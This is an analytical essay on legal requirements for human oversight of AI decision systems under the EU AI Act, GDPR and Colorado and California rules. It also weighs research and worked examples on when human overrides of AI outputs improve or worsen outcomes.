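Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. McClune (2026) writes in *AI's human in the loop means you* that most global companies now have until December 2027 to comply.

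The Act therefore requires that an overseer be able to intervene, but Article 14 does not require anyone to check whether an override lasted or whether overrides improved the results. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* calls for rules that demand "a demonstrated ability to override the system". It also explains that under the GDPR, the EU data protection law that restricts fully automated decisions, regulators already refuse to count a token review as human involvement. The reviewer must be allowed to change the decision and must know enough to take all the evidence into account.

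The EDPS comes closer to asking for results, defining effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", such as preventing harm. But its briefing expressly offers no legal interpretation, so the definition is not binding. The briefing recommends regular external audits, including of how much operators rely on the system. One audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool's recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean either that they agreed with the tool or that they deferred to it. The briefing also describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal that institutions publish tests of how well their human oversight works.

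Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is more specific about the reviewer. It covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and insurance. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for a "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, consider the available evidence, have the authority to change the decision, and not default to the system's output.

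An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) set out what that authority involves. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, the organisation must protect her from retaliation, and the review must be able to change the outcome. Under the draft, if a person corrects wrong data about himself and asks for reconsideration, the organisation must also make the decision again and send him the result. It has no such duty to an employee who spots the same mistake.

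The state's attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains how they apply to hiring. If a recruiter sees an AI's score for a candidate before or during the decision, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision, which brings the tool under the law. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including that she analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to reach her own view. Evidence that the employer decided against the AI's output also counts.

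A record of disagreement is a poor test of any one reviewer. Suppose that 2% of an AI's recommendations are wrong and that she catches 80% of them without ever rejecting a good one. The chance that she never disagrees in 50 decisions is

0.984⁵⁰ = 45%

even though she checks every case carefully. An employer that wants evidence on file might also encourage her to disagree now and then, whether or not the AI is wrong.

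The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Staney reports that the rules were not yet final in early December. A court order has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to fix a violation. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses could not rely on the attorney general's stated plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". If the office follows that plan, it seems unlikely to pursue an employer that loses overrides through a careless data import.

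California's rules start on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. In both states, a business can therefore avoid some duties by giving its reviewers real authority. This is a useful incentive, but once a business avoids those duties, they no longer cover what happens when a reviewer uses her authority.

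None of these provisions requires an organisation to measure how often interventions take effect and last. A regulator could fairly simply ask organisations to report how many of one quarter's overrides were still in place a month later. The figure would not show whether the overrides were right, but it would show if a data import had erased them.

### Blame without power

Some critics object to relying on overseers at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a government can point to the human overseer. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

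Green's objection is especially serious when interventions are futile. If an organisation believes that a clerk is catching errors, it has less reason to fix the system or add another safeguard, so when her corrections are lost, people are less protected than they appear to be. But removing the clerk would not necessarily help. In Allegheny County, call workers limited the damage from faulty risk scores before the county discovered the fault. The evidence Green demands would distinguish these cases, provided that the agency tests both whether an overseer spots the fault and what happens after she intervenes.

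Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator with little control can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and its makers at the operator's expense. The EDPS also warns against making scapegoats of overseers. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends asking why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures did not help, before asking why the controller failed to act.

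Blame can motivate an overseer who has the power to prevent a failure, but it gives one without that power a reason to keep careful records of her objections or find another job. People do seem to notice whether they have that power. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a drone crash than those who had one. An employer or a court may still blame an overseer who had no such choice, particularly if she was in control according to her job description.

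### When overrides make decisions worse

All of this assumes that overseers should have more influence, but many of their overrides are mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

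Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) reports a later fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone also did better than AI combined with people.

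Poor results from a human and an AI working together do not prove that overrides are to blame. A person can worsen the results of a good AI by overruling it when it is right, or fail to improve on a bad one by accepting its errors, as many of the physicians did when the AI for classifying heart sounds broke down. These problems call for opposite remedies, since only the first is a reason to limit the overseer's power.

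Still, as an AI gets better, a larger share of overrides will be wrong, even if the overseer's skill stays the same. Suppose she overrides 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of good ones. A correct override saves 500 minutes, a wrong one wastes 500, and each override takes 20 minutes to make. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs, excluding inspection time.

| Faulty outputs | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Minutes saved if 40% take effect | Minutes saved if all take effect |
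|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 20,000 | 56,000 |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | −7,900 | −17,800 |

With the weaker AI, four out of five of her overrides are right, so making them all take effect greatly improves the results. With the better AI, three-quarters of her overrides are wrong, so an import that erases most of them limits the damage, and fixing the import would more than double the loss.

The result changes if a wrong intervention does less harm than a missed fault. Suppose the overseer can only pause an output and send it to a second reviewer, who always gets it right, and each pause takes the two of them 20 minutes in total. With 2% of outputs faulty, her 65 pauses take 1,300 minutes and save 8,000 minutes. So the case for letting overseers stop a system is often stronger than the case for letting them replace its decision with their own. Pausing can still do harm, though, for example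 by delaying a benefit payment.

Overrides are also more likely to help when the overseer knows something the AI does not. The call workers in Allegheny County had such knowledge, which may be why they did better than most of the judges.

An organisation could check each overseer's past overrides against what turned out to be right, and let only overseers with good records replace the AI's decisions. Doing this fairly would require many cases per person. The other overseers could still pause an output and refer the decision to someone else. They would need to hear what that person decided and why, or they might soon conclude that pausing is futile too.
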